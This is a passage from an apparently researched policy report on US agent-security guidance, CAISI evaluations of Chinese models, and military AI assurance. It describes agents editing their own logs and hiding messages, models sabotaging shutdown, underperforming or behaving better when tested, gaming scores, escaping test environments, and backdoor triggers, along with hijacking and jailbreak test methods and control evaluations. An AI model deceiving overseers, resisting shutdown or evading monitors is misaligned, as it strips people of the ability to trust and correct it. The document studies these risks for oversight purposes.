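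Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled a server timeout well but failed when someone reworded the request. Larger models were sometimes less consistent because they had more ways of approaching a task. In 18 months, the models became no better at predicting which open-ended tasks they would get wrong.

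The researchers describe an airline agent that approves a refund on only three of five identical attempts. A customer who is refused can ask again, so the airline's refund policy no longer controls who gets a refund. The researchers think unsupervised agents in critical infrastructure will probably need to succeed between 99.9 and 99.999 percent of the time. At 1,000 actions a day, that means between one failure a day and one every 100 days.

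Models have improved much since late 2025, so the measurements may no longer describe the best agents. The larger limitation is that an agent can be reliably misaligned. An agent that uploads customer records to an outside server every night is perfectly consistent and may predict its own success very accurately. Only the safety metrics could detect the problem, and only if somebody had thought to forbid the upload. Reliability tests would usefully supplement tests for misalignment but couldn't replace them.

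### What NIST has published since

In May 2026, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026). According to its abstract, commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption. They also agreed that basic cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting, and they saw a role for government in guidance, information sharing and standards. The abstract doesn't divide the threats into types or mention misaligned objectives.

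Most of the standards work that followed is about attackers or access. In November 2026 NIST released a new draft of its attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), for comment until 18 December. The draft, which NIST (2026) describes as focused on attacks on agents, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has no obvious place for an agent that goes wrong without an attacker.

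NIST is also working on how to identify agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second article in a series on the subject, came out in October. If an agent has its own credentials, a log can show whether an employee or the employee's agent deleted a file.

NIST's control overlays may be the most consequential project and also the slowest. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, all meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. By 20 October 2026, the project page had an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents. The overlays will draw on the attack taxonomy, the misuse guide and a guide to secure development. Anthropic had said that each of these leaves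 out agents that have not been compromised, and the overlays will have the same gap unless the drafters cover such agents.

### The six agencies' guidance

On 1 May 2026, less than two months after CAISI's deadline for comments, cyber agencies in five countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate, released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 30 pages of guidance for organizations. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of these five countries.

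New Zealand's cyber agency, which co-wrote the guidance, lists "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour" separately from threats to agents and vulnerabilities within them (NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*). Digital Watch reported that these risks include goal misalignment and deception. The guidance tells organizations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" until security practices and standards mature (quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*). Until then, it tells them to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

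This is firmer than CAISI's request, which raised the possibility of misaligned agents and invited comment. It also complicates the contrast between Britain and the United States, whose cyber agencies seem to have agreed on the subject more easily than the officials who write mandates. Britain's cyber agency and two American ones, CISA and the NSA, signed the same text on misaligned agents a month before Trump signed an order that left the subject out.

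The usefulness of the joint CISA and ACSC guidance depends on who reads it. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), the guidance addresses organizations that design and develop agents as well as those that deploy and operate them. A hospital that buys an agent can withhold a permission or keep a slower process that it knows how to reverse, but it usually can't retrain the model.

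### A definition for control incidents

In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA defined an "SI control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which CAISI helped to write. SI is the new federal term for AI. An agent causes such an incident when it takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the policies, controls or security measures that its operator uses to define its task or to keep people in charge of it.

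The definition counts attackers among the people who can instruct an agent, so the agencies don't treat a hidden instruction or a planted backdoor as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition therefore covers only the uncompromised model described in the January request. The agencies also distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or its information. An AI system is the source of a control incident, and the harm can occur outside computing, such as an unauthorized payment or the movement of a machine.

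Anthropic had asked for such terminology in March, though the break-ins by AI agents that summer probably did more to produce it. The agent that sent its message through a calendar invitation would likely meet the definition if the message mattered, because it got around an implicit rule. The accounting model that invented figures and edited its own log would likely meet it too, because editing the log defeats human oversight. Anthropic's third example is harder to classify because it looks more like a misunderstanding than a breach of any control. A user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from one person, and it deletes both sets when the user meant only last month's emails from that person.

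The agencies wrote their ten practices mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. gHale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that they apply especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Much of the advice is familiar, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and running drills. Less familiar advice for developers includes watching the channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and expecting agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

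NIST may now add the idea to its general guidance. A report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants covers harms from "unintended actions" as well as attacks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists, among areas for future work, an update of the incident response guide, whose seven examples all begin with an attacker.

### What the controls do to a misaligned agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Training rewarded the agent for clearing the invoice queue, so when a manager disputes an invoice, the agent sometimes marks the dispute as settled and pays. The company follows good security practice. The agent has its own login and a complete log, and it can pay only approved suppliers, up to $10,000 at a time.

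These measures prevent the worst outcome, such as the agent sending a million dollars to a stranger. But they don't block payment of the disputed invoices, because each one comes from an approved supplier and falls under the limit. An auditor who finds the payments in March can see which agent made them, and the company may get some of the money back, but in April the agent will still be settling disputes it shouldn't be settling.

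The table compares how common measures work when an attacker has hijacked an agent and when the agent is misaligned.

| Measure | Hijacked agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (only the access a task needs) | Limits what the attacker can reach | Limits the damage, but not harm within its permissions |
| Agent identity | Shows which agent acted | Shows which agent acted |
| Logging | Can show where the hostile instruction came in | Shows what the agent did, but often not why |
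| Screening incoming text | Can stop the attack | Does nothing, because there is no hostile text |
| Human approval | Can stop a harmful action | Can stop it, if the agent describes the action honestly |
| Rollback | Reverses some of the damage | Reverses some of the damage |

Some of the most promising defenses against hijacking assume that the model itself can be trusted. CNAS describes a design in which one model plans every step before reading anything untrusted, and a second model carries out the plan with as few tools as possible. A hostile email then can't change the plan. But if the planning model is the one that marks disputes as settled, the design commits the second model to a bad plan.

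Human approval also becomes less effective as agents take more actions. Anthropic warns that people who face hundreds of requests in a session start clicking through them. CNAS gives the example of an agent that takes 50 actions and presents three for approval, which leaves the person with an illusion of oversight.

Monitoring can make misalignment worse if developers use it carelessly. CNAS cites OpenAI research in which penalizing a model for bad intentions visible in its reasoning didn't stop the misbehavior and taught the model to hide it. If a security team sends every alert to the developer as training material, the agent could learn to trigger fewer alerts without behaving any better.

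The controls are still useful. Least privilege limits the damage, whatever the cause. Anthropic argues that no model will ever be perfectly robust to hostile inputs, and that any security depending on perfect behavior will eventually fail. The same reasoning applies to alignment. The controls also produce evidence. A developer who learns about the settled disputes can look for the flaw in training, but only if the customer keeps the records and reports what happened.

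### What is left out, and what binds anyone

The January request covers only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excludes a model that deceives a doctor who asks it for advice but takes no action of its own, as well as the training process that gives a model its goals. CAISI did ask about security during development and about agents that companies use internally, and the October practices apply inside the laboratory, so developers now have government advice on what to do if an agent acts on its own during training. That advice covers containing the agent, detecting what it does and reporting it, but none of the ten practices covers training a model to pursue different goals. Of the proposals described here, only the one from CNAS tried to put such training into a security standard, and NIST has not yet published a standard that includes it.

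Nothing in this work binds an AI company. NIST's notice of the request, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, promised "voluntary guidelines", the October practices are voluntary, and the six agencies' guidance is advice. Customers can make such documents binding by writing them into contracts, and Anthropic says that large companies and regulated industries already demand security guarantees before they adopt agents for sensitive work. The overlays could have more force with federal agencies, which have to apply SP 800-53 to their own systems. An overlay that required agencies to test agents for uninstructed actions, and not only for hijacking, would give suppliers a reason to fix the model as well as contain it.

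## US government tests of Chinese AI models

CAISI has not issued a security standard for agents yet, but it has already tested the values of Chinese AI models. In July 2025 the White House directed it, in the AI Action Plan, to evaluate Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the party, quoted the passage in a letter to Lutnick a year later.

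"Alignment" has an unusual meaning in US government tests of Chinese models. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in 2023 the Chinese government ordered the country's AI companies to teach their models "core socialist values". A Chinese model that repeats the Communist Party's line may therefore be aligned in the usual sense, because it is doing what its developer intended. The US government worries that the developer answers to a rival government.

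### Why the developer's country matters

Suppose a publisher in Ohio builds a history tutor for schools on a free Chinese model. If the tutor tells pupils that the army restored order in Beijing in June 1989 and leaves out the people it killed, they learn the Chinese Communist Party's version of events. This can happen without anyone in Beijing knowing that the tutor exists. The developer may have made the model answer this way to satisfy Chinese regulators, without considering American users.

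The same developer might also obey a secret order to plant a backdoor. American officials usually can't question its engineers or read its training records, so they have to judge the company by its products. Many Chinese models spread quickly because they are open-weight. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI company, CAISI reported that downloads of its models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. The increase was from a low base, and downloads measure use only roughly.

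### Hijacking and harmful requests

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all the benchmarks.

In security tests, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to obey instructions that an attacker had planted. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords in a simulated environment. The ratio doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded, but Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 percent of hijacking attempts, so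 the danger was large for at least that model.

CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. With one common technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains its methods in more detail. (Z.ai is the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI.) For the hijacking test, CAISI put each model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It chose four harmful tasks that an attacker might want done and three places to hide the instruction, for 12 combinations. For each combination, it tried 31 publicly known attacks in practice scenarios, kept the one that worked best on that model, and measured how often it succeeded in new scenarios. This is closer to what a real attacker would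 do than trying one standard attack on every model.

None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system design attacks for each model, using one harmful task and one place to hide the attack. GLM-5.2 resisted for more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models. DeepSeek's models had been easy to hijack less than ten months earlier, but that result did not extend to GLM-5.2.

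The results on harmful requests were mixed. CAISI staff wrote 30 plainly malicious hacking requests and picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. AI graders decided whether each answer fully complied. The staff also counted relevant keywords in each answer, because a jailbroken model may agree to help but offer nothing useful. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

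### How the narrative test works

According to Daily Security Review, the DeepSeek evaluation included 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* says CAISI asked them in English and Chinese. CAISI's main finding was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated them at rates of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese.

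CAISI ran a larger version of the test on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results on 12 December 2025. Each question comes with a set of party talking points. An answer's score is the percentage of those points it agrees with, and a model's score is the average across its answers. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very little in Spanish or Arabic. R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, and warned against comparing the new scores with the old ones.

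The results depend heavily on who wrote the talking points and who decided whether an answer agreed with one. CAISI's two summaries identify neither, and the Kimi summary refers readers to the full DeepSeek report for the method. The two measures also seem to differ slightly, since the September result counted narratives that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading, while the Kimi score counts talking points, some of which could be true.

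Slant can be hard to score when every sentence is defensible. CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek's model was asked about the atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. The model referred vaguely to international concern and added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". A grader looking for talking points would count that remark, but one looking for false statements might not.

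CAISI's summary calls models with high scores "censored", but repeating propaganda is different from refusing to answer. A model that refuses every question about Tiananmen Square repeats no talking points, so it could score zero unless the graders penalize refusals. In January 2025, the security company Promptfoo asked DeepSeek's model 1,156 sensitive questions and counted the refusals. A test that measured both propaganda and refusals would be more informative than one that measured only one of them.

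The academic study *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) chose its questions differently, drawing 1,200 from Chinese-language news. The researchers put them to R1 and an OpenAI model in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, which produced 7,200 answers. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, scored the answers against a rubric, and people also annotated answers. Without the human annotation, the result would have been hard to trust, because an OpenAI model was scoring answers from both its own company's model and a competitor's. The researchers found significant differences between the two models.

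The wording of a question also affects how a model answers. The Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025) asked R1 to calculate the probability that China would invade Taiwan and that the invasion would succeed. With the question framed as a military estimate, R1 answered that invasion was unlikely and victory not guaranteed, which Beijing would not have liked. A list of 190 questions covers only a few of the ways people ask about such subjects.

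The evidence on language is inconsistent. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, tested with more than 100 prompts, gave almost the same censored answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The models tested did not include Kimi, and a company's own chatbot may have filters that the downloadable model lacks. If so, the Ohio publisher would get fewer censored answers than a user of the company's app.

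### What slanted answers can't show

The narrative test is good evidence of what a model will tell people on certain subjects, but it can't establish why. Kimi's higher score in Chinese might come from deliberate training for the home market, or from learning to write Chinese from a censored internet. A security official would care about the difference, because deliberate training would show that a developer can and does shape the model's politics on request.

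A high score also does not show hidden intent, because a model that repeats the party line to anyone who asks does so openly. The narrative test therefore measures something close to the opposite of the "covert, malicious behavior" in CAISI's founding statement.

A backdoor could go unnoticed in testing. A Chinese coding model, for example, could write sound software unless the project files mention a particular American defense contractor, in which case it adds a subtle flaw. The same model could answer every question about Tiananmen Square truthfully, and testers could give it a million ordinary coding tasks and find nothing because none of them mentioned the contractor. CAISI's summaries of five evaluations between September 2025 and July 2026 don't report a backdoor, but the evaluations mostly tested skill, hijacking, safeguards and political answers, so the lack of a reported backdoor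 is weak evidence that none exists.

### Were the comparisons fair?

Critics could object that CAISI chose comparison models that favored America. R1 came out in January 2025, about seven months before GPT-5, which is a long time in this industry. The cost comparison was also narrow. CAISI found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

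CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, answers much of this complaint. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. It gave each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the gap between the two determined the model's chance of success. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind, whereas the company's own choice of benchmarks suggested about two months.

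To compare costs, CAISI excluded American models that were much weaker than V4 Pro or much more expensive per token (the unit of text that companies charge for). That left only GPT-5.4 mini, and V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks. CAISI published this result even though it favored a Chinese company.

CAISI's treatment of safeguards is harder to defend completely. For the GLM-5.2 report's tests of hijacking and harmful requests, CAISI ran the American models with the extra filters their developers provide to the public. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, acknowledging that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. This setup fairly represents what a company gets when it downloads a model. Anyone with the model's weights can also remove its refusals, so even good results on these tests would be little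 guide to what a determined criminal could do with it.

CAISI left the American models' extra filters on for the safety tests and switched them off for the tests of skill, to measure the most the models could do. Each choice suits its purpose, but together they make the American models look as capable and as safe as possible. The public can't buy that combination, because the versions on sale have the filters on. CAISI could fix this by also reporting how much the filters reduce the models' skill.

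Lutnick announced the DeepSeek evaluation in political language, declaring that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", but the researchers described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review. CAISI's later reports on DeepSeek's prices and on GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking suggest that trade rivalry affected the announcements more than the measurements. The rivalry also affected what CAISI measured, because the White House had asked for tests of Chinese talking points.

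American models were given the same questions as a baseline. This comparison was more thorough than one by the media-rating company NewsGuard, which tested five Chinese models on ten false claims but ten Western models on only two of them, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low cost open source AI models*. There is no sign that CAISI has tested any model for agreement with the American government's talking points. American developers are under no general order to teach their models the ruling party's values, which is a good reason to examine Chinese models first, but American models may still have a slant of their own. *Hawkish AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that DeepSeek-V3 and some American models leaned toward escalation in foreign policy crises.

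### The reports after June 2026

The June 2026 halt on CAISI's publications was to last while the government carried out Trump's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote a letter asking for publication to resume. It praised the center's findings on DeepSeek for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

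The halt was only partial. Less than three weeks after Budd's letter, CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2, and two more reports followed. All three were about Chinese models. Officials may have relented, or may never have intended the halt to cover foreign models.

| Published | Model | What CAISI tested | Chinese government narratives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Skills, cost, hijacking, harmful requests, adoption | Yes |
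| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Skills, adoption | Yes |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Skills, cost | No |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Skills, hijacking, harmful requests | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking skills and safeguards | No |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking skills | No |

In August, Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, and asked whether it would test for them in future. CAISI had stopped publishing these results by 1 May, a month before the executive order, so the June halt can't fully explain the change. CAISI may have kept running the test without publishing the results, or it may have prioritized testing for hacking as Chinese models got better at it.

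*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, shows that change of emphasis. It describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. By early December, NIST listed no test of a Chinese model after GLM-5.3, and CAISI's newer publications were guidance.

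Private companies have published more about GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked on protected versions of Claude. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, so a repeat of the test by CAISI would be more persuasive. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

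### The same fault in an American model

Ignoring instructions has no obvious connection with Chinese politics. Any developer could accidentally train a model that ignores instructions, but CAISI's founding statement mentions hidden misbehavior only in adversaries' systems.

Even critics of the administration tend to see such faults as a foreign problem. In his letter, Khanna mentions that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and asks how the Commerce Department would prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models. He doesn't ask about the American agents that also broke out of tests that summer.

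There is a reasonable case for treating Chinese and American models somewhat differently. CAISI has agreements with the leading American developers, and officials can call their engineers or take them to court, so outside testing matters more for companies that officials can't reach this way. The case is stronger for deliberate sabotage than for accidental faults, because a developer may not know about an accidental fault and so couldn't disclose it when asked.

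Most of CAISI's methods would carry over easily. Its tests for hijacking and harmful requests already include American models. It could adapt the narrative test by asking an American model about its own developer's products, safety record and competitors, and flagging false statements that flatter the developer. The comparison between languages may be even more useful. CAISI found that Kimi answered the same question differently in different languages. Testers could likewise keep a task the same and change only whether the model seems to be under observation.

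CAISI's staff can also find misbehavior they weren't looking for. NIST reports that during one hacking test, the staff discovered that agents had found the answer in a configuration file, where someone had left it by mistake. This kind of checking works on models from any country.

Access could be a bigger obstacle with American models. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models but used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. Researchers can study a downloaded model's internal workings and rerun it as often as they like without the developer noticing. To do the same with a closed American model, CAISI would need the developer's permission, which it could seek in its testing agreements.

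Accidental faults are also hard to find because they could appear in any kind of task, whereas anyone testing a Chinese model for slant knows to ask about Taiwan. CAISI's automated system for designing hijacking attacks might help, since it already searches for weaknesses specific to each model. Staff could set it to search for ordinary situations, with no attacker, in which a model deceives its user or ignores an instruction.

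## Reliability and control as conditions for military use

Armed forces have their own reasons to want AI that behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. A commander may have to recall a group of armed drones because a ceasefire has begun. If the drones' training rewarded completed missions so heavily that they sometimes ignore a recall, they could restart the war. The commander needs alignment research to prevent this, even if they don't worry about AI takeovers or identify with AI safety.

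The tests the military already uses for weapons may not show how reliable an AI model will be in combat. Engineers can fire a few hundred missiles on a range, count the failures, and expect a similar failure rate in combat after allowing for dust and weather, because a missile works the same way whether or not it is being tested. An AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and if it behaves better during tests, its results are poor evidence of what it will do in combat.

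### Directive 3000.09 and the 2020 principles

American defense officials wanted control over autonomous machines well before today's chatbots. Ash Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after a person has switched it on. Carter wanted to make unintended attacks rarer and less harmful. The directive's list of possible causes includes human error, coding mistakes and enemy hacking, but it is not exhaustive, so a weapon that had learned the wrong goal would also fit.

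The Pentagon revised its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in January 2023. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that commanders must still be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials must review some weapons before development and again before fielding. The word "appropriate" leaves room for weapons that fire without a person approving each shot. According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in an archive of AI policy documents, the directive also requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to act in unintended ways.

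This amounts to a rule against loss of control, but it covers only weapons, so a model that recommends targets to a human officer may fall outside it. DefenseScoop found that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the reviews to particular weapons. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA.

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for all of its AI, including software unrelated to weapons. Two of them, that AI should be reliable and governable, bear directly on misalignment. According to the Pentagon's testing guidebook, a reliable system consistently does its intended job well and avoids doing "undesirable things". A system is governable if people can "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". In 2022 officials drew up 64 tasks for putting the principles into practice.

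### The October 2025 memorandum

Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, NIST and CAISI were to refine the military's guidance on responsible AI and write a standard on AI assurance. Assurance means evidence, gathered before and during use, that a system does what it is required to do and nothing it is forbidden to do. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, published that October, Pistillo and Stix (2025) proposed what that evidence should be. Both work at Apollo Research and later helped write the memorandum on AI as an insider risk.

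Pistillo and Stix argue that scheming defeats the principles of both reliability and governability. A model that hides its faults during testing can build an excellent record without being reliable. Scheming also makes governability harder, because people won't deactivate a system for unintended behavior they haven't noticed. In simulations, some models have tried to sabotage their own shutdown, though Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that scheming in current models may not be an imminent danger.

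No known test can prove that a model is reliable, they write, though some tests can show that it isn't. They compare these tests to a background check, in which investigators look for anything discreditable. At a minimum, they want testers to look for a model that:

- disables its own monitoring
- copies itself out of the system
- deliberately underperforms
- sabotages a task
- secretly reports on its users
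- games its scores
- gains access to forbidden tools
- lies about what it has done

They also want agencies to run "control evaluations", which start from the assumption that the background check missed something. People play a misaligned model and try to get past the monitors and access limits around it. The results are useful only if the players are at least as good at this as the model would be, and if the safeguards work as well in real use as in the exercise. The first condition will become harder to meet as models improve.

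Apollo specializes in tests for scheming, so it has an interest in government agencies demanding them. But the argument doesn't depend on Apollo running the tests, because CAISI or a military laboratory could run them.

### An intelligence model that recognizes tests

Suppose an intelligence agency buys a model that reads intercepted messages and writes a nightly assessment of whether a hostile army is about to attack an ally. During training, senior analysts graded its drafts and gave slightly higher marks to those that matched their own views. The model learned to leave out messages that contradicted its readers' views, but to include them when a task looked like an exam, because exam graders have an answer key.

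Before accepting the model, the agency tests it on 1,000 old cases. In 900 of them, the dates are years old and the files are suspiciously tidy, so they look like tests. Testers disguise the other 100 as live work. The model omits a crucial message in 1 percent of the obvious tests and 9 percent of the disguised ones, which is nine cases in each group. The model passes because its overall omission rate is 1.8 percent, below the agency's limit of 2 percent.

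Pistillo and Stix's recommendation would have caught this, because under it agencies would consider the circumstances in which a model fails as well as how often. If the agency had applied its 2 percent limit to each group separately, the model would not have passed. The gap between the groups is more worrying than either figure because it suggests the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

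Pistillo and Stix also want agencies to set acceptable failure rates before testing starts. Officials who have already spent two years and a large budget on a model will be tempted to decide afterward that a 9 percent failure rate is acceptable. Pistillo and Stix admit that nobody can yet justify an exact threshold for scheming, so they recommend a range, with stricter limits for uses such as warfighting.

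The model might also detect the disguise, in which case both groups would show 1 percent and the agency would approve a model that leaves out far more in real work. Pistillo and Stix concede that convincing traps are hard to build and that models are getting better at detecting them.

The agency would then need control evaluations. Its analysts could write 100 assessments that each leave out one crucial message, and see how many the agency's checks catch. One check might be a weaker but more trusted model that reads the same messages and flags omissions. If 30 of the 100 get through, the agency can't yet rely on its checks and might have a person read a random sample of the original messages every night.

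An off switch would do little good here. The agency could shut the model down in seconds, but a false report of a quiet night looks exactly like a true one, so the agency might not discover the problem until the invasion began.

Even if the model passes every test, Pistillo and Stix would start it on unclassified, low-stakes work, such as summarizing newspapers, and gradually give it more sensitive tasks. When a monitor flagged something odd, testers would save that situation and rerun it thousands of times in the laboratory to see what the model might have done next.

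Agencies could write much of this into contracts without waiting for new guidance. The Pentagon buys many AI prototypes through flexible agreements that let it set the criteria for success, and a company whose prototype succeeds can win the larger production contract. Pistillo and Stix propose including limits on scheming in those criteria. This is probably their most practical suggestion, since it gives the company a financial reason to fix the model. The limits also matter because the public will probably never get to use models built for classified networks, so outside researchers can't find the faults that the agency missed.

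### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Three months later the Pentagon's leaders instead gave priority to speed. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, adopted an AI strategy signed by its secretary, Pete Hegseth. In a race with rival militaries, he wrote, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth didn't define alignment. In a document about AI, the sentence reads most naturally as a remark about systems that don't quite do what people want, and an official deciding whether to delay a model could reasonably take it as an instruction not to delay it. But he may have meant only that staff shouldn't wait for every department to agree, since elsewhere in the strategy he uses "aligned" for policies that agree with one another.

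Hegseth's practical instructions matter more than that sentence. The Pentagon must deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release, and must treat a supplier's ability to support this as a main criterion when choosing suppliers. He lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that staff must eliminate where they slow fielding. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Project leaders have to report how fast they deploy AI, but he doesn't ask anyone to measure how often it deceives its users. One project will develop agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

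Hegseth had a serious argument for the Pentagon's AI-acceleration strategy, although many critics shared the view in the headline of Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). An army with outdated software may lose soldiers that a better-equipped one would have saved, and newer models are often more dependable than the ones they replace. He also wanted operators to use new tools early and report problems "within days not years". That would expose many faults that laboratory tests would miss, but not the omissions of the intelligence model, because its users would not notice them.

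Thorough testing could also fit into 30 days. Computers can run thousands of automated tests in that time, and six people working full time could spend about 1,000 hours attacking the model by hand. They would have to be specialists, ready to start whenever a new model came out, but the Pentagon's division for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten positions as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

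### Whose instructions a model should follow

Hegseth also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's contracts for AI services. In February 2026 this demand led to an open dispute with Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

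Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets with no person involved. The Pentagon could in principle have answered that objection with test results, but not Anthropic's objection to surveillance, which would have applied even if Claude had done the job perfectly.

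Unclear definitions made the dispute harder to resolve. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. For example, an officer might launch a drone with orders to destroy any tank in a certain valley. The drone picks its own targets, so it seems to meet the 2012 definition, but the officer might reasonably say that a human made the decision. Two sides could therefore sign a contract banning autonomous weapons and still disagree about whether the ban covers that drone.

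The usual definition of alignment has a similar problem, because it assumes that a model's developers and users want the same thing. Pistillo and Stix had pointed out the previous October that a model could follow its developer's written principles and still work against a government customer who wanted to use it for spying or weapons research. It might report the customer to the press, or to company staff without security clearance. The customer could regard such a model as an insider threat even if the developer considered it aligned.

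The requirement for reliability doesn't settle which of them should prevail, but it gives both a reason to rule out secret resistance. If a model openly refuses an order, the officer can complain to the company or use another tool, but if it pretends to comply and does the work badly, the officer may act on the result.

### The rules since June 2026

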